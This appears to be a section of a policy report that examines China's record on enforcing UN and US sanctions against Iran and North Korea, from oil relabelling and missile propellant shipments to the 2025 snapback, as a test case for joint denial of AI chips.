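Chinese customs data have recorded no imports from Iran since 2022. Sellers transfer the oil between ships at sea and relabel it. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Where China Gets Its Oil* finds evidence of this in the figures for other countries. In 2025 China recorded imports of 1.3 million barrels a day from Malaysia, which produced only 535,000 barrels a day in 2024. Even if Malaysia had sent its whole output to China, about 765,000 barrels a day must have come from elsewhere, much of it from Iran and some from Venezuela. After Malaysia announced stricter rules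 on transfers at sea in July 2025, traders seem to have started labeling the oil as Indonesian instead. China's recorded imports from Indonesia, a net importer of oil, rose from less than 3,000 to 291,000 barrels a day in a year.

Iranian oil comes ashore at Chinese commercial terminals, and customs records it under a false origin. Customs officers could hardly miss that the declared country of origin exports more than twice the oil it produces. With North Korean coal, Beijing could at least say that smugglers had avoided its ports. The Chinese state tolerates the trade in Iranian oil, whatever the refineries' private motives.

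The refineries buy Iranian oil because it is cheap. Reuters calculated that Iranian Light cost $8 to $10 a barrel less than Omani crude. At the 2025 rate of purchases, that discount comes to between $4 billion and $5 billion a year. Obeying the American sanctions would have cost Chinese buyers roughly that much, not counting any rise in world prices if Iran's oil had disappeared from the market.

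### Which dealings broke UN sanctions

Many accusations against China run UN and American sanctions together. The table separates them for its main dealings with Iran.

| Chinese dealing | UN sanctions | US sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying Iranian oil | No ban in any resolution | Penalties from 2012 to 2016 unless exempt, and again since November 2018 |
| Selling petrol to Iran or investing in its oilfields | No ban in any resolution | Penalties before 2016, and again since November 2018 |
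| Moving money for Iranian banks and companies | Ban on paying those on the UN list | Penalties for dealing with a much longer list |
| Supplying goods for uranium enrichment or ballistic missiles | Ban from 2006; from 2016 allowed only with the Council's approval, a rule that lapsed for missile goods in October 2023 | Penalties throughout |

China's ordinary purchases of Iranian oil therefore broke only American sanctions. This is true whether or not the UN sanctions returned in September 2025, which is disputed, because the earlier resolutions never banned buying Iranian oil. The Security Council also never put Iran's national oil company on its sanctions list. A refinery could still have broken the UN asset freeze by paying a company that was on the list, such as one belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

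Beijing does not recognise the American sanctions as binding on Chinese refineries. The oil trade is strong evidence that China will not enforce them against its own interest, but we can infer little from it about whether China complies with UN sanctions. Chinese sales of missile parts and propellant ingredients to Iran are a better test of UN compliance.

### The blocking order of May 2026

On 24 April 2026 the US Treasury blacklisted Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, which can process 400,000 barrels a day. It was the fifth Chinese refinery on the list and the largest. Hengli denied trading with Iran. Kpler (2026) tracked an average of 253,000 barrels of Iranian crude a day to the island where the refinery is located, but it could not identify the buyers, and other companies also have storage tanks there. Asia Times (2026) reported that four days after blacklisting Hengli, the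 Treasury warned foreign banks that it was prepared to sanction them as well.

China responded on 2 May with a measure it had never used before, under rules its commerce ministry issued in January 2021 against foreign laws that stop Chinese firms from trading normally with a third country. An affected firm reports the problem within 30 days, and a group of ministries judges whether the foreign law is unjustified. If they decide it is, the commerce ministry can order people in China to ignore it. A firm may ask for an exemption, and a company that loses money because another obeyed the foreign law can sue for damages.

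The order covered all five refineries. According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), it forbids Chinese people and companies to recognise, implement or comply with the American sanctions on the refineries, and it binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. On paper, a Chinese bank that closed Hengli's account to comply with those sanctions would now be breaking Chinese law.

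Bloomberg's sources said that before the holiday that began on 1 May, China's financial regulator had already advised the largest banks orally to stop making new loans to the five refineries while they reviewed their exposure. It also told them not to call in existing loans. This private advice is compatible with the public order, since a bank that declines to lend on its own regulator's advice can say that it is not obeying the United States. But the advice protected the banks' access to dollars by limiting credit to the same refineries that the order defended.

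The order did not fully reassure the refineries' trading partners. In June, traders told Bloomberg that the sanctions on Hengli had deepened caution about Iranian oil and that thin profits gave them little reason to take risks, according to Energy Connects' *Iran’s Oil Lifeline Faces ‘Biggest Test Yet’ as China Steps Back* (2026).

China has shown that it can legally forbid its companies to follow an American blacklist. It could apply the same rules beyond these five refineries if Washington told Chinese companies to stop selling some other product to a target state. A joint denial agreement that relied on American sanctions to discipline Chinese sellers would therefore need Beijing to promise not to use this power.

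### China and the war on Iran

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and the US Navy began blockading Iranian oil shipments in mid-April. The US lifted the blockade for a time but reimposed it on 13 July, when a deal to halt the war broke down. Trackers count cargoes differently, so the estimates below are only roughly comparable.

The figures for 2024 and the summer of 2026 are from The National (2026). The September figure, a flow of about a third of the 2025 level, is from Gornall's *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?* (2026).

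| Period | Iranian oil reaching China (barrels a day) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 (peak) | Nearly 1.9 million | The National |
| 2025 average | 1.38 million | Center on Global Energy Policy |
| February 2026 | 1.8 million | Energy Connects |
| May 2026 | 160,000 | Energy Connects |
| July–August 2026 | 530,000 | The National |
| September 2026 | About 470,000 | Gornall |

China's crude imports from Iran fell by 91 per cent between February and May. Seven years of financial sanctions had not caused a comparable drop. China's crude imports from all countries also fell by 32 per cent from the first quarter to the second, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Part of the decline therefore reflects weak demand and the general disruption of shipping in the Gulf. The rest is mostly due to the blockade, so China should not be credited with cutting Iran off.

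Early in the war, Beijing instructed the independent refineries to keep making fuel even at a loss, and relaxed the instruction only when their losses mounted. Beijing could evidently direct these companies when fuel supplies were at stake, so it is hard to argue that they are too small and scattered for it to influence. This suggests that Beijing let them buy Iranian oil because it was content with the result.

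The state oil companies remained more cautious. Gulf Times' *China state refiners seen considering resuming Iran oil imports* (2026) reported that they were considering a return to Iranian oil in late June, before the deal to halt the war broke down. Liu and Chen (2026) found in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* that after the blockade resumed, sellers offered fewer cargoes for September and October delivery and prices jumped.

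In late August the United States sanctioned dozens of Chinese entities over their dealings with Iran and threatened an unnamed "major financial institution". China's foreign ministry replied that its relationship with Iran "should not be disrupted or undermined" and promised "all necessary measures" to protect its interests, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi signals defiance as US threatens sanctions over Iran help* (2026). Both sides held back from a larger clash. China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against Washington's Iran sanctions* (2026) noted that Washington did not list any large Chinese bank and that Beijing warned it would retaliate if the sanctions expanded significantly. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington a month later.

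Chinese refineries meanwhile looked for other suppliers. By early October they had agreed to buy up to 20 million barrels for October and November, mostly from Iraq and Qatar. That is about 330,000 barrels a day, roughly a third of what they had lost from Iran since 2025. Gornall attributes the change to economic self-interest and sees no sign that the refineries are taking Washington's side. China may have less to lose from future sanctions on Iran if Iraqi oil stays cheap, but the refineries will probably go back to buying Iranian oil if the blockade ends and the discount returns.

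American and European officials also accuse China and Russia of giving Iran satellite images and broader intelligence support during the war. Both governments deny it, according to ABC News' *Trump China trip* (2026). Giving such support would be much more serious than buying oil, because it would make China a participant in Iran's war effort. It might also breach UN sanctions, if they are back in force. Resolution 1929 bans services related to the use of major weapons, including missiles, which might cover images that help Iran choose targets. But a satellite operator could sell images without government approval, and images of a port or an airfield have civilian uses. The accusation would count heavily against China as a co-enforcer only if the accusers showed that the state had supplied the images, or had learned of the sales and let them continue.

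On 19 November Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In his opening remarks, Trump cited Iran as an example of such cooperation. The declaration they released afterwards did not mention the war.

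## Weapons technology sold through Chinese traders: private crime or state policy?

Missile-grade steel, graphite and guidance parts are a closer comparison to AI chips than coal or oil, because they are small for their value and most buyers have innocent uses for them. When a Chinese trader sells such goods to Iran or North Korea, the sale alone does not show whether Beijing was unable or unwilling to stop the trader. This matters for joint denial because a willing but weak co-enforcer needs staff, training and good intelligence from its partners, while an unwilling one may ignore the intelligence or even warn the seller.

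### Telling weak control from official tolerance

The useful evidence is conduct that would be common under one explanation and rare under the other.

| Evidence | If Beijing cannot stop the trade | If Beijing tolerates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to names and addresses | Acts on them, perhaps slowly | Denies, delays or asks for more detail |
| Prosecution | Tries the sellers it catches | Warns or fines them, if it does anything |
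| Repeat business | Sellers have to start again with new people and premises | The same people carry on at the same site |
| State companies | Stay out, or face punishment | Take part and keep official support |
| Similar offences that Beijing cares about | Also continue | Stop quickly |

The last row is the most informative, provided the two offences are about equally hard to police. The prosecution row is the weakest, because Chinese courts and security agencies can punish people without announcing it. Most of the accusations come from American prosecutors, in cases where the defendants never appeared in court. Beijing may refuse to help with such cases because it objects to American law, even if it disapproves of the sale.

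Weak enforcement can also result from neglect, which falls between inability and deliberate policy. A government with a limited number of investigators assigns them to the crimes it cares about most. A local official might then truthfully say that nobody was available to watch a graphite exporter, while a foreign diplomat could fairly call this a lack of will. Such neglect explains much of what happened in the earlier cases, but it explains the missile propellant shipments of 2025 and 2026 much less well.

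### Li Fangwei and Iran's missiles

Li Fangwei, also called Karl Lee, is a metallurgical engineer from Dalian. From 2006 until at least 2014, he supplied Iran's missile programme with gyroscopes, accelerometers, graphite cylinders, high-strength steel and aluminium alloy, according to *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023). His alleged customers included companies under UN sanctions. New York prosecutors charged him with 118 counts in 2009. Federal charges followed in April 2014, along with a $5 million reward for information leading to his arrest. The US Justice Department alleged that his front companies had made more than 165 transactions in US dollars, worth about $8.5 million, and it seized almost $6.9 million from US accounts held by the companies' foreign banks.

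American diplomats had given Beijing the names years before that. By August 2007 they had been passing on details of Li's main company, LIMMT, for 18 months, Forbes (2015) reported. China answered that it was still investigating, that it had already punished LIMMT and that the company's licence "has been revoked". In February 2008 an American diplomat returned with evidence that LIMMT was still trading.

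The Daily Beast's *Tehran's Chinese Missile Man* draws on leaked American cables, including one from April 2009 in which a Chinese foreign ministry official told the Americans that "China's business is its own business". That September Hillary Clinton blamed a lack of political will, and added that some Chinese officials probably thought missile sales mattered less than nuclear, chemical or biological ones. This fits China's conduct in the 1997 bargain over Iran, when it gave up nuclear sales but kept selling missile parts.

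China did have some real difficulty acting on American requests. The Diplomat's *Wanted* (2014), by two researchers at King's College London, found that Washington had several times asked China to act against companies that had closed or had never existed. Chinese companies do not have to register an English name, so an American list of 26 companies turned out to describe only 12. But all 12 used at least one of the same two contact addresses, so an investigator who had those addresses did not need the correct English names. In 2008 Chinese authorities apparently stopped Li from registering companies in his own name, and he used relatives' names instead. *Wanted* found little or no other enforcement over ten years.

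Court records suggest that China's leadership was neither protecting Li nor determined to stop him. Liu (2018) found in *Karl Lee, where is he now?* that Li's network sued other Chinese companies in 2015 and 2016 to make them complete sales. Some had backed out because they feared the goods would end up in weapons, and in other cases local export control officials had stepped in. The leadership would presumably have called off those officials if it had been protecting Li, and it would not have left his companies free to sue openly if it had been determined to stop him.

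Chinese police may have arrested Li in 2019. A German documentary released in 2023 suggests they did, based on a neighbour's account, a brother who could not reach him and a sudden silence among American officials. Lawfare's *Can the US Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?* repeats the suggestion and describes a secret deal between Washington and Beijing as the likely reason. *The talented Mr Lee* (Gibson, 2024) notes that no official evidence confirms the detention. If it happened, Beijing was able to stop a trader once it decided to, but it did so some 13 years after the first American complaints and chose to act in private.

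Li's business seems to have continued after his arrest, which counts against Beijing on the question of repeat business. In May 2023 American prosecutors charged Qiao Xiangjiang, an employee of Li's graphite company in Dalian, over a scheme to supply Iran between March 2019 and September 2022 with graphite suited to rocket nozzles and the nose tips of missile warheads. The company had been under American sanctions since 2014, and its 80,000-square-metre factory was easy to find on satellite images. The trade may have shrunk a great deal. Film-makers who walked into the factory in August 2021 saw rusted machinery and overgrown plants, and the payments that prosecutors traced were two transfers of several thousand dollars each. But Li's younger brother still owned most of the company, and Krzyzaniak found that it remained legally active.

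Reuters reported in 2014 that China said it would "seriously deal" with violations of its own laws and that Washington should stop penalising Chinese companies. Qin Gang, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the indictment had damaged cooperation on nonproliferation, according to RFE/RL. In 2013, Li had told a journalist that he had broken no laws and no longer took orders from Iran.

### Dandong Hongxiang and North Korea

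China moved far more quickly against Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, a trading company on the North Korean border run by Ma Xiaohong. The company did more than $530 million of trade with North Korea between 2011 and 2015, according to an Astro Awani report on a study by two research groups. Most of that trade was presumably in ordinary goods, but it also included aluminium oxide and tungsten compounds, which can be used in uranium centrifuges and missiles.

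American prosecutors alleged that from 2009 to 2015 Ma and three colleagues moved dollars for Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, a North Korean bank under American sanctions, and hid its role from banks in the United States. The Justice Department's *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies* reports that the government also sought the money in 25 Chinese bank accounts but did not accuse the banks themselves of wrongdoing. A 2019 indictment alleged the use of more than 20 front companies, according to the department's *Four Chinese Nationals and Chinese Company Indicted for Conspiracy*.

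The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that American prosecutors went to Beijing twice in August 2016 to present their evidence. Chinese authorities detained Ma the same month. *US Sanctions and North Korea WMD trade* (2016) records that they had accused the company of "serious economic crimes" by the time Washington published its charges on 26 September. A State Department spokesman said the case proved that the two countries could work together. Names and account numbers had led to an arrest within weeks, whereas in Li's case they had led only to years of assurances.

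There are several possible reasons for the difference, and only the first reflects well on Beijing. North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon that January, which gave Chinese leaders reason to be angry with it. The accounts were at Chinese banks, and cooperating may have helped keep those banks off an American blacklist. Ma was also in trouble at home, where she reportedly lost her seat in the Liaoning provincial assembly that September in a vote-buying scandal that removed hundreds of delegates. The phrase "economic crimes" could refer to any of this. China never publicly said that she had breached a UN resolution, and it is not known to have announced a trial. When the American charges were made public, China's foreign ministry objected to "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's courts against conduct in another.

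Ma's lawyers could also have pointed out that the UN did not sanction Korea Kwangson until March 2016, six months after the alleged scheme ended. This would be only a partial defence, because prosecutors say the bank was working for two North Korean entities that were already on the UN sanctions list.

A company this size was hardly hidden from the state. The Associated Press investigation that RUSI excerpted describes an unnamed Chinese firm whose trade in aluminium oxide closely matches Hongxiang's. It reports that the firm's customers included China's Ministry of Commerce, which was bidding for projects in North Korea. The same ministry issues export licences. That does not prove that anyone there approved the tungsten shipments, but officials who wanted to inspect the company's books could easily have found it. The arrest was not part of a general crackdown either, since it came in the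 month that China imported a record amount of North Korean coal.

### ZTE and other companies with state owners

The trade sometimes involved state companies as well as private smugglers. In 2012 it emerged that a state-owned company that supplied missile-launching vehicles to China's military had also supplied them to North Korea. China denied that anyone had broken export rules and told the UN Panel of Experts that North Korea had promised to use the trucks for moving timber. The trucks later appeared in military parades carrying missiles. Hibbs (2012), in *Assessing UN Trade Sanctions on North Korea*, wondered whether the influential company had decided for itself what it could export.

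Hibbs compares China with West Germany. Until the German government tightened its laws about two decades earlier, well-connected German firms could often count on trade officials to overlook lucrative but sensitive contracts. Germany had a capable civil service and did not want to arm the buyers, but officials enforced the rules only after a decision at the top of government. This suggests that capacity alone does not produce enforcement, and that a lax record can change within a few years.

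ZTE, a telecommunications company in Shenzhen, is the largest Chinese firm to have admitted selling to both target states. State-owned aerospace companies held about half of its biggest shareholder. In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty in a Texas court to conspiring to export American goods illegally, obstructing justice and making a false statement. The US government said ZTE had sent Iran about $32 million of American-made equipment without licences between 2010 and 2016, and had made 283 shipments to North Korea of controlled goods such as routers, microprocessors and servers. The company agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. In internal documents that the US Commerce Department had published a year earlier, ZTE managers discussed the risk of trading with five countries under American embargoes and how to keep the trade going.

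ZTE's crime was under American law and involved American components. Prosecutors did not charge the company with supplying a weapons programme, and most of what it sold to Iran was not under any UN ban. The case is therefore weaker evidence about China's respect for UN sanctions than the size of the fine might suggest. The Chinese government had no part in the prosecution. Its officials said they opposed unilateral sanctions, but they also told Chinese companies to obey local law abroad.

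In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and barred American companies from supplying it. ZTE could not make its products without American chips, and within weeks it stopped its main operations. Xi Jinping raised the matter with Donald Trump, who announced in May that the two of them were working to get the company back into business. ZTE then paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance officers chosen by Washington. Xi had intervened personally to save a company that had admitted selling to North Korea, though he had other reasons to do so, above all tens of thousands of jobs. But the pressure to reform the company came entirely from the United States, and it worked because ZTE depended on American parts, as Li's graphite business did not.

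### North Korean programmers and stolen cryptocurrency

Thousands of North Korean programmers, known as IT workers, take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities and send most of their pay home. The UN Panel of Experts estimated in March 2024 that they earned $250 million to $600 million a year. In October 2025, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which eleven governments set up outside the UN after the panel ended, estimated that 1,000 to 1,500 of them were living in China. Their presence there breaches Resolution 2397, which ordered countries to send North Korean workers home.

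Public accusation changed little for one employer. In September 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Yanbian Silverstar, a company in the Chinese border province of Jilin, and named its North Korean chief executive. In December 2024 American prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans who had worked for it and a sister company in Russia. The prosecutors alleged that the scheme earned at least $88 million and lasted until March 2023, more than four years after the Treasury's announcement.

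North Korean hackers often use Chinese brokers who trade outside the regulated exchanges to turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Experts believe the hackers stole more than $3 billion in the years before November 2023, according to the Associated Press investigation. In 2020, American prosecutors accused two Chinese brokers of laundering more than $100 million of it, and in 2023 they made a similar accusation against another Chinese middleman. Anthony Ruggiero, a former US Treasury official, told the news agency that Chinese banks are less rigorous because their government does not push them.

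When the UN panel asked China to investigate clothing companies that were probably employing other North Korean workers, China replied that it could do nothing, because the panel had given the companies' names only in Korean and English and China's business register "uses only the Chinese language". The Li case shows that this problem can be genuine, but China could have asked for the Chinese names or sent someone to check. Eric Penton-Voak, a former coordinator of the panel, thought such excuses ludicrous for a state with China's powers of surveillance.

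The brokers and the programmers should be judged differently. Chinese citizens may convert only $50,000 a year into foreign currency, and underground brokers help wealthy people get around the limit. The government badly wants to stop this, and it declared all cryptocurrency trading illegal in 2021, but the brokers still operate. If Beijing cannot shut them down to protect its own currency, it plausibly cannot stop them from serving North Korean hackers either.

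North Korean programmers living in China are much easier to find, because they need housing, permission to stay and a good internet connection, and China monitors all three. China has also acted forcefully against online crime that hurts its own people. When gangs in northern Myanmar were defrauding Chinese citizens, it pressed the armed groups there so hard that they and the authorities handed over 41,000 suspects by the end of 2023, according to Chinese police. A police force that can get that many people out of a foreign war zone could find a thousand North Koreans in Jilin and Liaoning. Some Chinese officials may prefer to leave them where they are, because the workers pay rent and wages to local partners and sending them home would annoy Pyongyang.

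### The Export Control Law and the rare-earth licences

Until 2020 China controlled sensitive exports through separate regulations on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods, most of them issued between 1997 and 2002. They covered many of the items Li sold. Researchers writing in The Diplomat thought that Chinese authorities still couldn't explain the rules to industry without outside help, which Beijing was unlikely to request and the US Congress made hard to offer. In 2004 China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that coordinate their missile export controls. The members rejected the application because of China's record, so China claimed to follow the group's rules without taking part in its work.

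The Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020, brought these regulations under one statute. The Ministry of Commerce licenses dual-use exports, and customs checks them at the border. Exporters must submit documents that identify the final user and the intended use. The ministry can put unlisted goods under temporary control for up to two years, and can bar exports to particular foreign buyers. A company that sells controlled goods without a licence can be fined up to ten times the value of the sale, and serious cases can go to criminal court.

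Article 12 matters most for weapons technology. Like the catch-all clause in the UN resolutions, it requires a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or ought to know, that they might be used in weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. The exporter also needs a licence if the ministry warns it of this risk, so one letter to a chemical company would be enough to restrict an unlisted chemical. Further regulations took effect in December 2024, together with a single list of about 700 dual-use items.

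China demonstrated these powers in 2025. It refines around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, it imposed export licensing with immediate effect on seven of them and on magnets that contain them. Officials asked foreign buyers detailed questions about who would use the magnets and for what. In May China exported 74 per cent fewer magnets by weight than a year earlier, according to its customs data, and carmakers on three continents had to pause production.

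Rare earths are easier to control than most goods because a few state-backed groups dominate production, but other minerals have leaked despite Chinese export bans. China banned sales of antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants, to the United States in December 2024. Over the next five months, the United States imported more than 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined, Reuters found in July 2025. Much of it had evidently come from China, and Beijing started a campaign against mineral smuggling in May 2025. Even a ban that China's leaders cared about, aimed at their main rival, let large amounts through at first, so a few leaks to Iran or North Korea would be compatible with an honest effort to stop them.

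The rare-earth licences are a fair standard for judging how well China could control exports in the spring of 2025, when large cargoes of a missile ingredient were leaving its ports for Iran. They are not a reliable guide to 2007, when China had fewer export-control officials and older rules.

### Missile propellant for Iran, 2025–26

Sodium perchlorate is a white salt used in fireworks and flares. Factories can also convert it into ammonium perchlorate, the main ingredient by weight in solid missile fuel. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the Middlebury Institute in California, estimates that 2,000 tonnes would supply about 500 missiles. The sequence below combines ship tracking with claims by European intelligence officials.

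| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| January–February 2025 | Two Iranian ships carried about 1,000 tonnes from China to Bandar Abbas, Iran's main port |
| April 2025 | An explosion at the port, probably of this chemical, killed at least 70 people; the United States sanctioned Chinese suppliers three days later |
| May–June 2025 | Another ship carried 1,000 tonnes from Taicang, near Shanghai |
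| June 2025 | Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war, and Iran used up much of its missile stock |
| September–October 2025 | Ten to twelve shipments brought a further 2,000 tonnes |
| February–April 2026 | Five Iranian ships left the port of Gaolan, in southern China, probably with more |

Nobody outside the trade is known to have opened a container from the 2026 voyages, so analysts inferred the cargo from the ships, the chemical terminal where they loaded and earlier deliveries. *China Fuelling Iran's Ballistic Missiles* (Yan, 2026) reported that four of the five ships had docked in Iran since the war began on 28 February, and that two had falsely declared Vietnam as their destination. If all five were full, they carried enough for about 785 missiles, though *Suspected Chemical Shipments From China to Iran Raise Concerns* (Morgan, 2026) notes that bombing may have destroyed the factories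 that would use the cargo.

The United States had already named the companies publicly in its April 2025 sanctions, which identified Shenzhen Amor Logistics as the firm that coordinated shipments for an Iranian buyer working for the Revolutionary Guards (summarised in Willkie, 2025). Two of the Chinese companies on that list were still supplying the chemical in the autumn, according to *Western intelligence says Iran is rearming despite UN sanctions, with China’s help* (Bell and Mezzofiore). In a November letter, two Democratic members of Congress complained that the shipments had continued "unabated" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). China is not known to have investigated either company.

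Beijing's best defence is that the shipments of early 2025 broke no UN rule, because the UN's controls on missile goods for Iran had lapsed in October 2023. The sanctions that Britain, France and Germany restored on 27 September 2025 would cover later shipments, but China does not accept that they are in force. By Bell and Mezzofiore's own dates, one of the later autumn arrivals, the *Elyana*, left China on 18 September, before the sanctions returned, although they write that only the first autumn cargo did. The *Barzin* is a better example of a shipment made after the sanctions returned, since satellite images showed it loading at Gaolan on 1 October.

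Even if the UN sanctions are back in force, Sharifi's *Sanctions Gray Area Helping Iran To Replenish Missile Stockpile* places the chemical in a grey area. The UN list includes ammonium perchlorate but not sodium perchlorate, from which Iran makes it. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, believes the catch-all clause should cover the sodium salt. He also thinks Beijing may be asserting a right to make its own decisions about anything the UN has not expressly banned. In some cases, the buyer's identity could settle whether a sale is prohibited. The US Treasury Department's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Missile and UAV Procurement Networks* describes an Iranian agent who bought dozens of tonnes for Parchin Chemical Industries, a company under a UN asset freeze, but does not identify the country the chemical came from.

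Asked about the autumn shipments, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was "not familiar with the specific situation" and that China applied its export controls according to its international obligations. By April 2026, China officially described the trade as "normal commercial activity". The spokesman's answer had left open the possibility that the government did not know about the shipments, but the later position treated the trade as acceptable. A government that takes this view has no reason to look for the sellers.

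Other facts also make weak control a poor explanation. Thousands of tonnes of a bulk chemical are much easier to notice than Li's alloy tubes. The ships belonged to Iran's state shipping line, many were already under American sanctions, and in 2026 they all loaded at one port. Isaac Kardon, also of the Carnegie Endowment, said that China could have invented a customs delay and that letting the ships go was "a deliberate policy choice". Events at other Chinese ports that week support him. On 7 March 2026 The Washington Post reported that two of the ships had left Gaolan. *Enabling Iran* (2026), a timeline by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress and is generally critical of Beijing, reports that on 11 March China stopped exports of refined fuel to protect its own supplies, including any cargo that had not yet cleared customs. Fuel exports are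 easier to stop by decree because they come from a few large refiners who depend on export quotas, but holding two Iranian ships at a single terminal would have been easier still.

This is good evidence that China tolerated the sales, but not that its leaders ordered them, since private companies could have made them for the money. It also doesn't show that Beijing would let Iran buy anything it asked for. The commission, though critical of China, accepts that the country has largely refrained from selling Iran complete weapons since the mid-2000s.

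Reports during the war put that restraint in doubt. Trump said in July 2026 that Xi had promised him at their May summit not to give or sell Iran weapons, and that the promise covered Chinese companies. Four days later Reuters reported that Iran expected 300 to 400 Chinese-made shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles within weeks, through a middleman in Hong Kong. China had denied an earlier report of such a deal in April. On 29 September the United States sanctioned 13 people and companies over Iranian weapons purchases, including some in China and Hong Kong (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement*). One was Seyyed Asghar Alizadeh Tabatabai, whom *Treasury Sanctions 10 Targets Over Iran Weapons Procurement Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) identifies as the Iranian defence ministry's representative in Beijing. The Treasury accuses him of buying finished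 weapons as well as components.

Chinese security agencies would know of a foreign defence ministry's agent in Beijing. That doesn't prove they let him buy weapons, and the Treasury has not published its evidence. The anti-aircraft missiles would be a clearer test of state involvement than the propellant, because only companies with state authorisation may export arms from China. If Iran received several hundred of them from a Chinese supplier after Xi's promise, Beijing would have to show that someone had stolen or diverted them, and punish whoever did it.

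## Who decides which states are to be denied

American officials treat the missile propellant that reached Iran in 2025 and 2026 as proliferation, while Chinese officials call it normal trade. The two governments disagree about whether Iran should still be a target state, and better policing of Chinese exporters would not resolve that disagreement. Joint denial needs an agreed list of target states and a way to add or remove them. Whoever controls the list also decides how much trade and goodwill each partner must give up.

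### From "rogue states" to the "axis of evil"

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American strategists began to treat a few small, hostile countries as a separate category. In a 1994 *Foreign Affairs* article, Anthony Lake, Bill Clinton's national security adviser, named five "backlash states": Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The more common term was "rogue states". Clinton used it for Iran in 1997, on the same day that China secretly promised not to start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran.

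In June 2000, days after the first summit between the two Koreas, the State Department replaced the phrase "rogue states" with "states of concern". George W. Bush brought the old phrase back. In January 2002 he called Iran, Iraq and North Korea an "axis of evil", and that September his National Security Strategy defined rogue states as those that brutalise their own people, disregard international law, seek weapons of mass destruction, sponsor terrorism and "hate the United States". Donald Trump's 2017 strategy called Iran and North Korea "rogue regimes".

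China could accept some of these tests. Inspectors can establish whether a state is secretly building nuclear weapons, and the Security Council has acted on such findings. But Beijing has no reason to withhold anything from a country just because it hates the United States.

The label has also followed the needs of American diplomacy. Pakistan was never on Lake's list or in Bush's axis, although its scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. After September 2001 Washington needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 Bush took North Korea off a separate American list of state sponsors of terrorism to keep nuclear talks going, and in 2017 Trump put it back. Each decision may have been sensible, but a partner that had promised to follow the American list would have had to change its rules every time. Hendrycks and colleagues, who use the phrase "small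 pariah states", likewise give no test for a pariah and name no body to apply one.

### Why China wants the Security Council to choose

On 2 October 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, called sanctions a special tool that the UN Charter gives the Security Council to help bring about political settlements. Sun also complained that some sanctions have no clear, workable way out and become a long-term shackle on the country concerned, according to Xinhua's *中方强调联合国安理会制裁体系要持续完善* (2026). In March another Chinese delegate had warned that the Council's actions should not serve "the political agendas of individual countries", according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026).

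The principle has some merit, since a Council decision binds every country and an American blacklist does not. It is also convenient for China, which can veto any proposal to target it or a friendly state.

Sun's complaint about exits has merit because a sanctions resolution without an end date stays in force until the Council adopts another one to lift it, and any permanent member can veto that too. China can therefore stop a new state from being added to the list, and the United States can keep North Korea on it indefinitely. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to solve both problems by giving the sanctions an end date and letting the deal's participants restore them before then if Iran broke its promises.

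### How snapback worked in September 2025

Resolution 2231 reversed the usual effect of a veto. A participant in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council that it believed another participant was significantly failing to meet its commitments. Six earlier resolutions on Iran would then come back into force unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted. Any permanent member could veto the resolution to keep them lifted, so one Western government was enough to restore them. If nobody triggered the procedure by 18 October 2025, the Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme.

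The United States had tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, including Britain, France and Germany, which argued that the United States was no longer a participant because it had left. These three countries never left the deal, so nobody could make this objection to them in 2025.

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it restricted inspections, and the IAEA could not confirm the location of its enriched uranium, which France put at 450 kilograms. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone snapback if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, accounted for the uranium and returned to serious negotiations. They gave formal notice of snapback on 28 August. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo that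 covered all of Iran's nuclear sites, including the damaged ones, but the Europeans wanted to see inspectors back at work.

On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft fell five votes short of the nine it required, so nobody needed the reversed veto to defeat it. China's delegate blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the deal, which he said had left Iran "with no choice but to scale back its compliance".

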